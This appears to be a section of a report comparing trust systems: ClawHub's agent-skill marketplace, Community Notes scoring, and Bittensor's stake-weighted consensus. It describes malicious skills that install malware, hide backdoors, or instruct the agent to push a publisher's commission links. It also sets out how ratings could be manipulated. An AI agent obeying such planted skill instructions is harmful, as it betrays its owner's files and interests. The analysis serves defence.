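ClawHub took the opposite approach and opened first. It is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its owner's computer. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches the agent a new task and can use the agent's access to files and accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub let anyone upload skills by default. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* (2026), publishers needed only a GitHub account more than a week old.

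The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and directed users to install a supposed prerequisite that was malware. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

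According to Koi, the audit began when researcher Oren Yomtov's own OpenClaw agent asked who was checking the skills it installed. Yomtov then validated every finding. Most of the malicious skills used nearly identical tactics, which made them easy to group. Two others were harder to spot because they hid a backdoor inside what looked like working search code. If that code worked as it appeared to, users who rated these skills by their results would have given them good scores.

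Other counts differ widely. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports at least 1,184 malicious skills. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, confirmed malicious payloads in 76, and found at least one critical security problem in 534. The companies counted at different times and used different definitions, so their figures cannot be combined into a single infection rate. All of these companies sell security products.

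VPN Central reports that researchers linked the 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. If so, removing everything from that account would have eliminated 57% of the skills, including any that no scanner had flagged. But banning an account is a weak penalty if its owner can publish again from another account that is a week old.

Download counts were a poor guide to a skill's safety. VPN Central notes that many malicious skills stayed online with thousands of downloads even after the first removals. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had inflated the download count of a harmless demonstration skill until it ranked first on the site, which showed that the counts were easy to fake. A genuine download doesn't show that anyone examined the skill before installing it.

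ClawHub responded by adding a way to report suspicious skills. It then began screening skills automatically with VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and ClawScan, which analyses a skill's code. Unit 42 (2026), the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. The company JFrog had publicly disclosed one in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Another used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the original campaign and had passed the automatic audit.

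Two of the five skills were financial schemes rather than ordinary malware. One presented itself as an adviser on banks and brokers. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and instructed the agent to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations after ClawHub had inspected the skill. A network that allows skills to fetch outside material has to check that material repeatedly, because a single review covers only what was there at the time.

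OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that the chip company NVIDIA would also help to screen skills. The screening probably stopped many crude copies of the first campaign, but Unit 42 did not report what share of malicious skills had got through.

These events are stronger evidence about open publishing than about reputation. None of the reports describes scoring publishers on their past accuracy, so nobody can say how well that would have worked. Skills can also carry recognisable malware, which gives scanners more to look for than a false note does.

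### Community Notes and agreement across groups

Community Notes has tested a form of reputation with human contributors since 2021, when Twitter launched it as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Joining requires an account at least six months old and a verified phone number. New members can only rate notes until enough of their ratings match the notes' eventual status. They can then write notes, but they can lose that right if other members find too many of their notes unhelpful.

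A note does not become public just because most raters like it. In outline, the scoring model assumes that

predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's quality + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The software finds the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty that keeps them small. It learns the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without information about anyone's politics. A note normally becomes public when its quality reaches about 0.40.

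For example, suppose the baseline is 0.4 and two groups of equally lenient raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If everyone in the first group finds a note helpful and nobody in the second does, then, ignoring the penalty, a quality of 0.1 and a note viewpoint of −0.5 fit the ratings exactly. The predicted ratings are 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. The quality would still be 0.1 if the first group supplied 90% of the ratings. A note that 80% of each group finds helpful has a quality of 0.4, which is just high enough for it to appear.

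The software also scores the raters. After a first round, it leaves out raters whose ratings matched the outcome less than about two-thirds of the time, then fits the model again. As in Dawid and Skene's method, a rater's influence depends on agreement with a result that the raters produced. A rater who guesses which notes will succeed can therefore earn influence without checking any facts.

Sixty fake accounts on one side would achieve little under this model, because their approval would mostly change the note's viewpoint rather than its quality. To publish a false note, an attacker would need accounts that the software places in both groups. Blocking a true note is much easier. Suppose each group has 50 raters and 90% of each would find a note helpful, which gives it a quality of 0.5. If 15 of those raters in one group switch to "not helpful", that group's approval drops to 60% and the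 note's quality to 0.35, so it stays hidden.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports similar results from simulations. Malicious raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted when they made up 5–20% of all raters. The simulated system also hid many helpful notes when raters were merely biased towards their own side.

Public notes seem to be accurate, at least on medical questions. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But the study covered only public notes on a subject with good evidence, and it did not measure how many correct notes stayed hidden. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never became public.

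The other large problem is delay. Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46%, but cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%, because many people had already shared the post before the note appeared. A store of technical notes could avoid some of this damage by holding back new entries until enough members had rated them, but this would also delay honest entries.

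In 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes, though people still decide which ones appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a 2026 field study, ran one such program for three months. Raters with different political views scored its roughly 1,600 notes higher than human notes on the same posts. This is evidence that AI can write notes that people on both sides accept. It is weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, because raters can also be won over by fluent writing. AI programs can also write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them.

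To work among coding agents, the method would need groups that disagree for different reasons. Grouping agents by model might not be enough, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Bittensor and agreement weighted by stake

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. It has many subnets, each for one kind of task. In each subnet, members called miners supply models or answers, and others called validators score them. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, which includes coins that other holders have assigned to it.

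The network combines the scores with a rule called Yuma Consensus. For each model, the consensus score is

the highest score w for which validators with at least half of the stake gave w or more.

The network lowers any score above the consensus score, w, to w. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a model 0.30, 0.25 and 0.90. Validators with 65% of the stake support a score of at least 0.30, but only the third supports 0.90, so the consensus is 0.30 and the third validator's score is lowered to 0.30. The network pays for the model according to the stake-weighted average of the capped scores, which is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.30, or about 0.28. It adjusts these averages so that all the models in a subnet share a fixed reward.

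Validators earn more when they have backed the models that the consensus favours. A validator with a small stake therefore gains little by inflating a friend's score. Splitting its stake among 60 accounts doesn't help either, because the total stays the same. But anyone who controls more than half of a subnet's stake can set every score. Money buys influence directly here, so Wilson's "pay to pollute" objection applies in full.

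Paying for agreement also encourages copying. A validator can skip the work of testing models and submit the consensus from the previous round. In 2024 the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, analysed this practice and found that copiers could earn more per coin staked than honest validators. An honest validator that notices a change in quality before the others loses income while it disagrees with them.

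Bittensor's main remedy for score copying is to keep new scores encrypted for a period, so that copiers can use only old ones. This makes copying unprofitable if the models' relative quality changes quickly enough. If the best models stay the best for months, old scores remain nearly as good as new ones.

*Bittensor Protocol* (2025), by Lui and Sun, analyses data from all 64 subnets active at the time. Stakes and rewards were highly concentrated, and rewards depended overwhelmingly on stake, with only a weak link to the quality of the work. For validators, part of this is deliberate, since the network weights their scores by stake, but it makes a validator's income a poor measure of its accuracy. Lui and Sun propose capping the largest stakes at the 88th percentile, which in their data raised the number of members who would have to collude to control a typical subnet. However, a cap on each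 account gives large holders a reason to divide their coins among several accounts.

### The four networks compared

| Network | Who may write | Who judges | What a bad record costs | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cq | Mozilla.ai alone in the commons; an organisation's own agents in its store | Human reviewers, then agents that confirm or flag | The unit loses confidence; no standard penalty for its author | No published test of resistance to poisoning |
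| ClawHub | At first, anyone with a week-old GitHub account | Scanners, users' reports and outside security firms | Deleted skills and a banned account | Counts of malicious skills before and after screening |
| Community Notes | Volunteers who have earned the right by rating, and approved AI writers | Raters who usually disagree | Less influence and possibly no right to write | Accuracy, delay, effect on sharing, simulated manipulation |
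| Bittensor | Anyone who pays to register a model | Validators, in proportion to stake | Lower income; newcomers can replace the worst models | Concentration of stake, link between stake and rewards, profit from copying |

Only Community Notes uses an individual's past record to decide both who may write and whose ratings count. Outsiders have also measured its results more thoroughly than any other network's, partly because X publishes the data and scoring code. But the record measures agreement with other raters, not accuracy. Cairn comes closer to scoring sources by results, but it has too few ratings to be tested as thoroughly.

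The networks also differ in what a member loses by starting again with a new account. A banned ClawHub publisher could return with another account after a week. In Community Notes, a replacement account has to be six months old, needs its own phone number and must earn the right to write notes all over again. A Bittensor validator can move its coins to a new account and keep almost all of its influence.
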